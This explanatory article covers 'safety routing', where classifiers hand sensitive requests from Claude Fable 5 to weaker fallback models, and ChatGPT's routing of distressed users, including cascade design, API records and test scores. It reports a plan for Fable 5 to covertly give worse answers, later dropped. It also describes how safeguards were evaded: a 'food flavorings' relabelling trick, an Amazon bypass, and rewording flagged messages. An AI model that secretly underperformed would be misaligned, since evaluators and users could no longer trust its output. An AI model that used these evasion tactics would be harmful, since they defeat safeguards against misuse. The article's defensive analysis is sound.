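# Safety routing: switching AI models when a conversation turns sensitive, and how it fails

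## What is safety routing, and why use it instead of refusing?

A person who asks Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, for help building a software exploit will often get a reply from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The chat shows a notice that the model has changed, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the person changes it back. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes this sequence.

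This is an example of safety routing, which means sending a request to a different model, or to a stricter mode of the same model, because an automated system has judged the request sensitive or dangerous. OpenAI does something similar for people in distress. Its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, called it a "safety routing system" in a September 2025 statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced.

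The router is the part of the service that chooses between two models, the default model and the fallback model. It relies on a classifier, an automated system that scores text or a model's internal activity for a particular kind of risk. If the score reaches a set level, called the threshold, this raises a flag and the router has the fallback model answer. Otherwise, the default model answers.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a very simple version, about 200 lines of code wrapped around an existing model. The code searches a prompt for warning signs, such as wording typical of a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards), and combines them into a score from 0 to 4. Harmless phrases that only sound violent, like "kill a process" in computing, usually lower the score. Anthropic's more elaborate classifiers are AI models trained on examples, and are smaller than the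 model they guard.

A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a risky one through (a false negative). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a false positive from the day after Fable 5's release in June 2026, when a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker one. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more risky requests but also flags more harmless ones, so only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake.

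### From saving money to reducing harm

Routing began as a way to save money and computing time. Large models are expensive to run and many questions don't need them, so a service can try a small model first or predict which model will do. In 2023, an early system called FrugalGPT matched GPT-4's accuracy on a test task at a fifth of the cost, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). In October 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router that scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 on Cloudflare's own benchmark, at a third of the cost, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). OpenAI's distress routing grew out of an existing router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

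A safety router sorts requests by how much harm an answer could do, whereas a cost router sorts them by difficulty, meaning how likely the cheaper model is to answer correctly. A request can be difficult but harmless, like a hard proof in number theory, or short and easy but sent by someone in danger.

The two criteria also favor different models. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 12 freely downloadable models on ordinary queries, where a good answer is correct and useful, and on security queries, where a good answer refuses a harmful request or resists a malicious instruction. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security but ninth on usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth on security but fourth on usefulness. The best answer length also differed. Qwen3-Coder-30B was far more useful with a budget of about 4,000 tokens (word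 fragments) than with a short one, but it was most secure with a budget of 120. A router tuned only for difficulty could therefore send a dangerous request to a model that handles it badly.

### Two purposes that need opposite fallback models

For people in distress, the fallback model is supposed to be more careful. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to switch to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when the system detects signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they spend longer on the context of a conversation and follow safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The fallback model is, if anything, more capable than the one it replaces.

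For dangerous technical requests, the fallback model is supposed to be less able to help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes the weaker claim that Claude Opus 5, its current fallback model for biology, cannot give a malicious user as much assistance. If a service mixed up its fallback models for dangerous requests and for people in crisis, it would send people in crisis to the weaker model and attackers to the stronger one.

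Missing a person in distress is also a more serious mistake than wrongly flagging someone. The person who is missed keeps talking to the default model, and a life may be at stake. The default model may still respond well, though, and OpenAI's router decides message by message, so it has another chance to catch the distress in the next message. A wrong flag does much less harm. Someone who was only writing about a sad subject gets a reply from a model they didn't choose, perhaps a slower one or one with a different tone. Users do mind this, though. Turley issued the September 2025 statement after what he called "strong reactions" to replies in chats with GPT-4o, an older model.

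When a classifier misses a dangerous technical request, the harm can fall on many people outside the conversation, and there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Anthropic considers the possible harm in biology catastrophic. A wrong flag gives a student or researcher a weaker answer than they paid for. So Anthropic accepts many wrong flags to avoid a few misses. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

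When safeguards miss a dangerous request, the harm also depends on how far the default model is ahead of everything else an attacker could use. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then tried the same demonstration on other models, including the fallback model Opus 4.8, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of OpenAI's models, and all of them could produce it. The safeguards had failed, but an attacker would have gained nothing that weaker models didn't already offer, and switching this request to Opus 4.8 would not have protected anyone.

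### The alternatives

The simplest alternative to routing is to refuse, which is still the default for developers who build Claude into their own products. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback model. Refusing involves only one model, but a user with a legitimate question gets no answer. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable."

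Benchmark results give a rough idea of the difference between routing and refusing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on a widely used index of model intelligence when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 declined. Its ranking dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. An earlier Anthropic design fell between refusing and routing. When a filter stopped a chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user could choose to continue with the older Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's help page.

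A service can also let the default model write a reply and then check it. The software in *Enmo Safety* replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative if the prompt's score is high and the reply contains practical instructions, such as numbered steps or quantities. This lets through alarming questions that have harmless answers, but the user still gets a refusal when the check triggers.

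A more ambitious approach is to train one model to answer sensitive requests well. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that the usual training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, works badly for "dual-use" subjects like biology and cybersecurity, where the user's intent is often unclear and a general answer may be safe while a detailed one helps an attacker. They instead trained models to be as helpful as possible while keeping the answer safe. They used this method in GPT-5 and found that it improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and made the model more helpful.

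This weakens the case for routing, because a user can get a partial answer without a switch. But OpenAI announced its distress routing only three weeks after the paper's date, so it apparently saw a use for both. Anthropic also combines several safeguards. It trains its models to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during the conversation and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, because it considers no single layer reliable enough.

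The method most similar to a model switch is a restricted mode, in which the same model answers under different rules. For example, *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, can give the model an instruction on how to handle a request when its classifier detects a risk of self-harm. ChatGPT's special behavior rules for teenagers are another example, though they depend on the user's age rather than the content of a message. A restricted mode needs no second model, and the user keeps the one they chose.

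A restricted mode can also be invisible to the user. In June 2026, researchers objected strongly to Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. They worried, among other things, that nobody could benchmark the model properly if it might be underperforming in secret. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company dropped the plan the day after the release and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

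### The case for routing and the case against

The best argument for routing is that it makes an overcautious classifier tolerable, because users still get an answer when it blocks a harmless question. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which would have been hard to defend if each block had meant a refusal. Because another model answered those questions, Anthropic could release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting for that classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Across all subjects, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

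Developers can also improve the classifier without retraining the large model behind it. Less than three weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon findings, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. A service that refused flagged requests could update its classifier just as quickly, but routing gives users a fallback model to use in the meantime.

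One argument against safety routing is that a router may do no better than one well-chosen model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with routers that try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They trained a router on some categories of harmful request and tested it on categories it had not seen, which is closer to real use. They compared it with the single safest model, chosen using the same training data. The typical difference was zero, and the router's average advantage was small. For most of the groups of models they tried, the router sent every new request to that single model.

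Using the safest model for everyone can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. In a pool of 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Their results apply only loosely to a system like Anthropic's, where the fallback model is meant to limit harm by being less capable.

Routing also requires safeguards on at least two models, because the fallback model receives the requests that the classifier flagged. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may block a request that Fable 5 has passed on, leaving the user without an answer. A fallback model can also route requests itself. Opus 5 takes over biology questions from Fable 5, but it has its own cybersecurity classifiers and passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation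 with Opus 5*.

David Kasten, head of policy at the research group Palisade Research, warned in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) that policymakers and the public may underestimate what AI can do if a weaker model often replaces Anthropic's strongest one.

Because routing depends on a threshold, two people can ask nearly the same thing and get replies from models of quite different ability. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who want to return to the default model that editing their previous message "often helps." This is useful to someone whose harmless question set off the classifier, but anyone trying to get a dangerous question past it can use the same advice.

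## How does a message get from the classifier to a different model?

The most detailed public description of a switch is in Anthropic's documentation for developers. Suppose a company has built a coding assistant on Fable 5 using Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. A customer uploads a file and asks for a working exploit for a bug in it. The company's software sends Anthropic the message, the file and the conversation so far, and Anthropic's classifiers check all of it. If they flag the request, the system assigns it a risk category, looks up the fallback model for that category, runs the request again on that model and labels the reply.

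### What the classifier reads

The classifier checks everything the default model reads. Anthropic lists the user's message, saved memory, web search results, files and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Kaplan (2026), in *A PDF Picked My Model*, describes asking for Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and getting Opus because of an undergraduate biology PDF.

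Earlier messages can also trigger the classifier, because software that uses the API normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. A request for an exploit is still included ten minutes later. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that resending a blocked request to the same model triggers the same block.

Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by considering "account trust signals", so two customers who send the same text may get different decisions.

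The classifier also reads the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's first classifiers checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, and attackers found ways around this. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless without the prompt. Anthropic then built an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced.

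### A cheap check on everything, then a stronger check on a few

The first classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, according to Anthropic. To reduce this, Anthropic now screens all traffic with a check that uses very little compute and runs a stronger classifier only on what looks suspicious. Engineers call this a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first step rejected most of the negatives.

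The check that needs little computation is a probe, a simple formula applied to the default model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For each token, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. A higher total means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the amount for Gemma 3 27B, a freely downloadable Google model. A probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

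Because the probe uses the default model's own activations, the default model must start processing a request before the router can reject it. A simpler router that only searches the prompt for warning signs can choose a model before any model runs.

A single odd word can produce a high score, so the probe uses a running average over recent tokens. Only a sustained stretch of suspicious text raises the average much. Some harmful conversations begin innocently, but each training example had one label for the whole exchange. Ordinary training would therefore have taught the probe to give high scores to harmless openings that came before something harmful. The researchers instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored highest, so it could score a harmless opening low and raise its score once the harmful part began.

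If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Positive scores lean toward harmful and negative scores toward harmless. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the second-stage classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, which leans slightly toward harmless. Combining the scores helps because the two methods make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons, the combination let fewer attacks through than either method alone.

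A flag from the probe only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low without annoying many users. In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, and hired people to attack each one:

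| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly cut the system's computation by a large amount, but the differences in security between the designs are less certain. Attackers found few serious weaknesses in any of the four designs: 13 in the first, then two, five and one. The gaps between the last three could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the probe did not make the system noticeably weaker.

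Anthropic says the final design of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same two stages for cybersecurity, with training data weighted toward long tasks the model carries out alone, because these could allow large-scale abuse. The cybersecurity classifiers may well add more computing, since ordinary programming probably resembles a cyberattack more often than ordinary chemistry homework resembles a weapons project, and a wide safety margin also produces more flags. The 1% figure excludes the computing needed to rerun flagged requests on a fallback model.

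Google and OpenAI also use cascades. At Google, a probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, according to *Exstill* (2026). The combination does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, Google had trouble getting a probe that worked on short inputs to work on long ones. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower reasoning-based classifier should assess. To avoid delays, it sometimes runs the slower classifier in parallel with the reply, so the verdict can arrive after the user has started reading.

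A weakness of all cascades is that the strong classifier never checks what the weaker one before it misses. Anthropic's probe keeps checking as the reply grows, so it can still catch a harmful exchange it missed at first, but some of the reply may already be on the user's screen by then.

### From a risk category to a fallback model

A flag from Anthropic's classifiers usually comes with a category, and the choice of fallback model is then a simple lookup. As of late 2026, the main routes are:

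| Risk category | From Fable 5 and 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Development of advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | None in the API | None | None |

Another category covers other kinds of harm, and some flags have no category. Developers can't look up all the routes for each model in the API. They find out where a request went by checking the response.

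The routes differ because Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and subject separately. Opus 5 can take over biology questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic considers it less capable at the long research projects that could lead to risky new discoveries in biology. Opus 5 is still a very strong model in general. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined measure of several benchmarks, against 60 for Fable 5 with fallback switched on.

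A less capable fallback model can also be worse behaved. Anthropic ran its standard behavior tests on Opus 5 with its safeguards on, using about 1,000 automated investigations per model. On several measures, Opus 5 with safeguards did worse than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 answered some requests and is more willing to go along with misuse. Anthropic argues that the system with safeguards is still safer, since Opus 4.8 can't give an attacker as much help. This is plausible, but the tests don't settle it because they mostly measured how willing the models were to help, not how much damage their help could do.

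Developers can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. They must choose from a list that Anthropic permits for each default model. By choosing the fallbacks, a company can make sure that only models it has tested will answer its customers.

### What the fallback model receives

If the classifier flags a request before the default model has written anything, the fallback model gets the same request and writes the whole answer. The blocked attempt makes the user wait a little longer for the first word.

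In a mid-stream block, the flag arrives partway through the reply. What happens next depends on whether the developer is streaming, which means showing the reply piece by piece as the model writes it. With streaming, the user has already seen part of the answer, so the API keeps that text, marks where the first model stopped and gives the text to the fallback model, which carries on from there. Without streaming, nobody has seen the partial answer, so Anthropic drops it and the fallback model starts again from the original request.

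When the switch happens during a streamed reply, only ordinary text passes from the default model to the fallback model. The fallback model doesn't receive any private reasoning the default model wrote or any tool call it started (an instruction to run other software, such as a search engine). The fallback model may therefore have to work out for itself why the default model took a certain approach, which could be a real setback in a long coding task.

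Before the next message, the developer's software should also remove any reasoning that came before the marker, while keeping the text and leaving the marker exactly where it was. It should remove calls to tools that it was supposed to run itself, but a call to a tool that Anthropic's servers run can stay if it has a result. Bricken and colleagues explain that other software can't read a tool call that stops halfway, and that one model's reasoning can make a request to another model fail.

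Reasoning from earlier in the conversation can also disappear. For example, only Fable 5.1 and its restricted-access counterpart, Mythos 5.1, can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produces, so the API removes it when Opus takes over. Opus receives Fable 5.1's replies to the user, but not the reasoning behind them.

In a streamed handover, the fallback model starts with the stronger model's partial answer, from an exchange that a classifier has just flagged. This creates a safety risk, because the fallback model is used for being less able to help with dangerous work, and the partial answer may give it help it couldn't have produced itself. Its own training and safeguards then have to stop it from completing a harmful answer. Dropping the partial text would avoid this, but the user would see one answer break off and another begin.

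### The record of a switch

Each reply from the API comes with a record that software can read. The example below is a simplified version of Anthropic's, with explanations in brackets. In it, Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request as a cybersecurity risk, and Opus 4.8 answered it.

```
model: claude-opus-4-8          (the model that answered)
content:
  fallback
    from: claude-fable-5        (the default model)
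    to: claude-opus-4-8         (the fallback model)
    trigger: refusal, cyber     (the reason and risk category)
  text: ...                     (the reply)
stop_reason: end_turn           (the reply ended normally)
attempts:
  claude-fable-5                (0 tokens written)
  claude-opus-4-8               (264 tokens written)
```

The zero next to Fable 5 means the block came before any output. If the block had come mid-stream, the number would be higher. In a streamed reply, the fallback marker would also come after Fable 5's text instead of at the start.

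If no fallback model answers, the record instead lists the stop reason as "refusal", and a separate field gives the category and a short explanation. A developer can see from the category which kind of risk the classifier found, but Anthropic's example doesn't identify the passage that caused the flag. If a customer has uploaded a dozen files, the developer may have to guess which one was responsible.

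The list of attempts is the most reliable part of the record. The fallback marker appears only when one model hands over to another during that reply. Once a conversation has moved to the fallback model, later replies have no marker, but the list of attempts still shows that a fallback model answered. A developer who counts only the markers will underestimate how many replies the fallback model wrote.

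### How long the switch lasts

After a switch, the API uses sticky routing, which sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. This saves time and money because the flagged text is still in the conversation, so requests to the default model would probably be blocked again every time.

To recognize the conversation, the API computes a hash from its opening part. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text but doesn't contain the text. The API stores the hash and the name of the model that answered for about an hour. When the next message arrives with the conversation attached, the API computes the hash again and looks for a match. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to store the messages for this purpose.

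The stored route applies only within one organization, meaning one API customer, so another company that sent the same conversation would start with the default model. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the route, so the API may try the default model again at any time, and developers have to allow for this.

The one-hour limit doesn't apply in Anthropic's own apps, where the model menu simply stays on the fallback model.

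Sticky routing also sends harmless messages to the fallback model. The customer who asked for an exploit might next ask for help with the layout of a web page, and Opus 4.8 would answer that too. Programs that use several AI agents at once limit this drawback because each agent switches separately. If one agent's request triggers a block, the others stay on Fable 5.

With per-message switching, the router chooses a model again for every message. OpenAI's distress router works this way, so someone who mentions a painful subject once can return to the default model with the next message. A false positive therefore does less harm. But the router also has to recognize the risk again each time, and a message like "how would I do that?" may look harmless without the message before it. Whether the router catches such a message depends largely on how much of the earlier conversation the classifier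 reads.

The broadest approach is to act on a whole account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Requests to those models then return an error instead of going to a different model, so the developer would have to choose another one. An account-level measure can respond to a pattern across many conversations that each look minor on their own.

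OpenAI may suspend a whole organization, including users who did nothing suspicious, if the organization doesn't send a separate identifier for each user. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A developer with thousands of customers therefore has a strong reason to send identifiers, because one customer's behavior could otherwise cut off everyone else.

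### When the switch doesn't happen

When a flagged message doesn't reach a different model, the most common reason may be that nobody turned switching on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that switching is off by default in the API. In Anthropic's apps, switching is automatic, but users can disable it, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation.

Developers also have to include the fallback setting in every request, because they can't turn it on once for a whole account. It is easy to miss a request. A "try again" button, for example, may use different code from the main chat window. If that code lacks the setting, the customer gets a refusal when a fallback model would help most. The same can happen when one AI agent starts another, because the second agent doesn't inherit the setting.

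Automatic switching isn't available for Claude Haiku 5.5 or for large batches of requests that a developer submits together. Developers can still detect the refusal and send the request to another model themselves.

Even with the right setting, the fallback model may be unavailable. Each model has a rate limit, which caps how much a customer can use it in a given time. If the customer has reached that limit or the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal without waiting, along with the name of a model the developer could try directly. This problem is likely to be worst when a classifier suddenly becomes stricter, because many more requests will need the fallback model at once. Anthropic advises developers to make sure their limits can handle the number of refusals they expect.

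How much this matters depends on the purpose of the routing. If someone has asked for an exploit, a refusal is a safe failure because an attacker gets nothing, though a legitimate user is inconvenienced. If a router for people in distress failed the same way, a person in crisis would get no answer. That service would need a different plan for when the fallback model is unavailable, such as letting the default model answer under stricter instructions.

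Some categories deliberately have no fallback model. Anthropic blocks attempts to make a model reproduce its private reasoning, because competitors could use that reasoning to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. In the API, no other model takes over these requests. Legitimate software can also trigger this block, for instance by instructing the model to write out its reasoning before each answer, and the developer then has to change the instructions.

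If every model on a developer's list declines, the customer gets the last refusal. Only a classifier can trigger the switch, so if Fable 5 itself refuses in its reply, the API treats that reply as the answer and doesn't try another model.

These failures can be hard to notice because the developer's software receives a refusal as a successful response, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and checking the difference between the two counts.

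Users can also miss a successful switch. Anthropic's record names the model that answered, but the developer decides whether to show that name to the user. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, Cursor, a popular code editor, still displayed "Fable 5" after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Users could find out only by checking their usage breakdown or bill.

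## How has ChatGPT switched models for people in distress?

In April 2025, a 16-year-old named Adam Raine died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit became news in late August (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). Other families and users also sued. By February 2026, a California court had combined several of the cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI, responding to a wrongful death suit over a US teenager, denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

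*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), published the day the lawsuit became news, described ChatGPT's existing safeguards and some of their flaws. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to respond with empathy and not to give self-harm instructions. The models also referred people to crisis lines, and classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules. But the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and the safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. The safeguards also focused on acute self-harm, so if someone said they felt invincible after two nights without sleep and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might respond with curiosity instead of a warning.

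OpenAI had already admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It estimated that GPT-5, released that August, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But some people still chose GPT-4o, and they would benefit from the newer model only if ChatGPT switched them to it.

### Why OpenAI chose reasoning models

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to switch people showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, as part of a 120-day program that also included parental controls.

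OpenAI's plan relied on GPT-5's existing router, which chose a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this." OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models, which replies they preferred and whether answers were correct. These signals make sense for ordinary questions, but training on them could make a router worse at handling distress, because someone in a crisis may prefer a reply that agrees with them. The plan didn't specify how the system would detect distress or whether OpenAI would train it on the same signals.

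OpenAI expected reasoning models to do better because of a training method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the company's written safety rules and how to reason about applying them before it answers. Suppose someone writes that they have given away their dog and finally feel at peace. A model that replies quickly might congratulate them, while one that reasons first is more likely to notice a possible warning sign, work out what its rules require and ask whether the person is safe. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reasoning helps models follow specific policies and resist attempts to get around them.

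This argument holds only if the rules cover the situation. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, but it didn't extend the self-harm section to signs of delusion and mania until October 27, 2025. A model could therefore have reasoned carefully in September and still had little specific guidance on how to respond to someone losing touch with reality.

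### What users found in late September

On September 27, before OpenAI had explained the new system, some users reported that ChatGPT was sending messages to a model they hadn't chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had begun a test. In the statement reproduced by Willison, Turley said that the router decided separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying subscribers were angry about the switches.

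Turley's description was broader than the plan's. The plan's example was "acute distress," but Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics," which could include grief, a breakup or a happy message to a chatbot. Turley also said the fallback could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for these conversations.

Users tried to identify that version from the technical data ChatGPT sends to the browser with each reply. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and found that some replies carried the model name "gpt-5-chat-safety." The data also showed that an automatic switcher was on. In one pair of messages, Lex asked ChatGPT to shorten its last reply. The plain request went to GPT-5, but when Lex added "That's amazing, Nexus," using Lex's name for the chatbot, the request went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

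Lex concluded that the router was reacting to emotional attachment to the chatbot as well as distress. Lex inferred this from one person's conversations, using another AI model to help analyze them. The second request contained praise and a name and came at a different point in the conversation, so any of these could have caused the switch. The data are good evidence that ChatGPT used a model with that name for some harmless messages, but they don't show what rule the router followed, how often it switched other users or how the model differed from ordinary GPT-5.

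The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also appeared to switch to a model called "gpt-5-a-t-mini" when a message might be asking for something illegal. This report too was based on what users had seen.

### The October change

The reasoning models had this role for only a few weeks. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its quick chat model, to better recognize distress, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* states that the updated Instant did "just as well" on these conversations as GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model. The router then began sending messages that showed signs of distress to Instant, for faster replies, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic mode, in which ChatGPT chooses the model.

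In September, the router moved people from a quick model to a slower one that was supposed to be more careful. From October, it used GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, as the fallback. Someone already using GPT-5 Instant would stay on it, while someone using GPT-4o would move to it for the sensitive message. The router now mainly gave users of older models the newer model's safety training.

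Test scores that OpenAI published in November 2025 make it possible to check both the original reason for using reasoning models and the claim that Instant had caught up. The table gives the share of replies that an automated grader judged not to break OpenAI's rules, in conversations chosen to be difficult:

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
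| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 47% | 25% | 94% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 81% | 69% | 99% |
| Self-harm: stated intent | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 98% | 86% | 94% |

The September plan looks reasonable by these figures, because GPT-5 Thinking did better than the August version of Instant on all four tests. But Thinking was only somewhat better in the hardest conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania, and still broke the rules in more than half of them. Its much higher scores on self-harm fit the idea that reasoning helps most when the rules are detailed, although OpenAI didn't test that explanation.

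The October version of Instant did far better than Thinking on delusions and emotional reliance, so targeted training made more difference there than reasoning did. On self-harm, however, Instant did not do "just as well" as Thinking. When people stated an intent to harm themselves, Instant broke the rules in 11% of the test conversations and Thinking in 4%. When people asked for instructions, Instant broke them in 6% and Thinking in 2%. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower, but self-harm was the risk that had prompted the routing.

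The pattern continued in the next two generations. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Instant scored 99.5% on mental health and Thinking scored 91.5%, but Thinking still scored slightly higher on self-harm, at 96% to 94%. A router that could tell these problems apart might have done better by using a different fallback model for each. OpenAI has described only one fallback model for distress after October.

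### What the 65–80% improvement measured

On October 27, OpenAI announced that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That figure mainly describes the update to GPT-5 Instant rather than the routing, which OpenAI mentioned in the same announcement.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report for GPT-5, compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of the default model. The tests covered 13 categories of text, including hate, extremism, sexual content and help with crime. Of the two new categories, one covered conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the other covered unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. An AI grader checked whether the replies broke OpenAI's rules.

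The mental health score rose from 27% to 93%, and the emotional reliance score rose from 51% to 98%. The two self-harm scores rose less, from 87% to 93% for stated intent and from 81% to 89% for instructions. In the November tests, both versions scored 89% on stated intent, so that gain is less certain than the others.

OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates improvement. If one student gets some questions wrong, an equally good student will probably do better on those questions. The rise from 27% to 93% is too large for this effect to explain fully, but the improvement in ordinary conversations was probably smaller.

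The 65–80% figure comes from a different measurement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often replies in real use failed to comply fully with the company's detailed guidelines. That rate fell by about 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for self-harm and 80% for emotional reliance. Such conversations are a very small share of ChatGPT's traffic, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures them can alter the results significantly.

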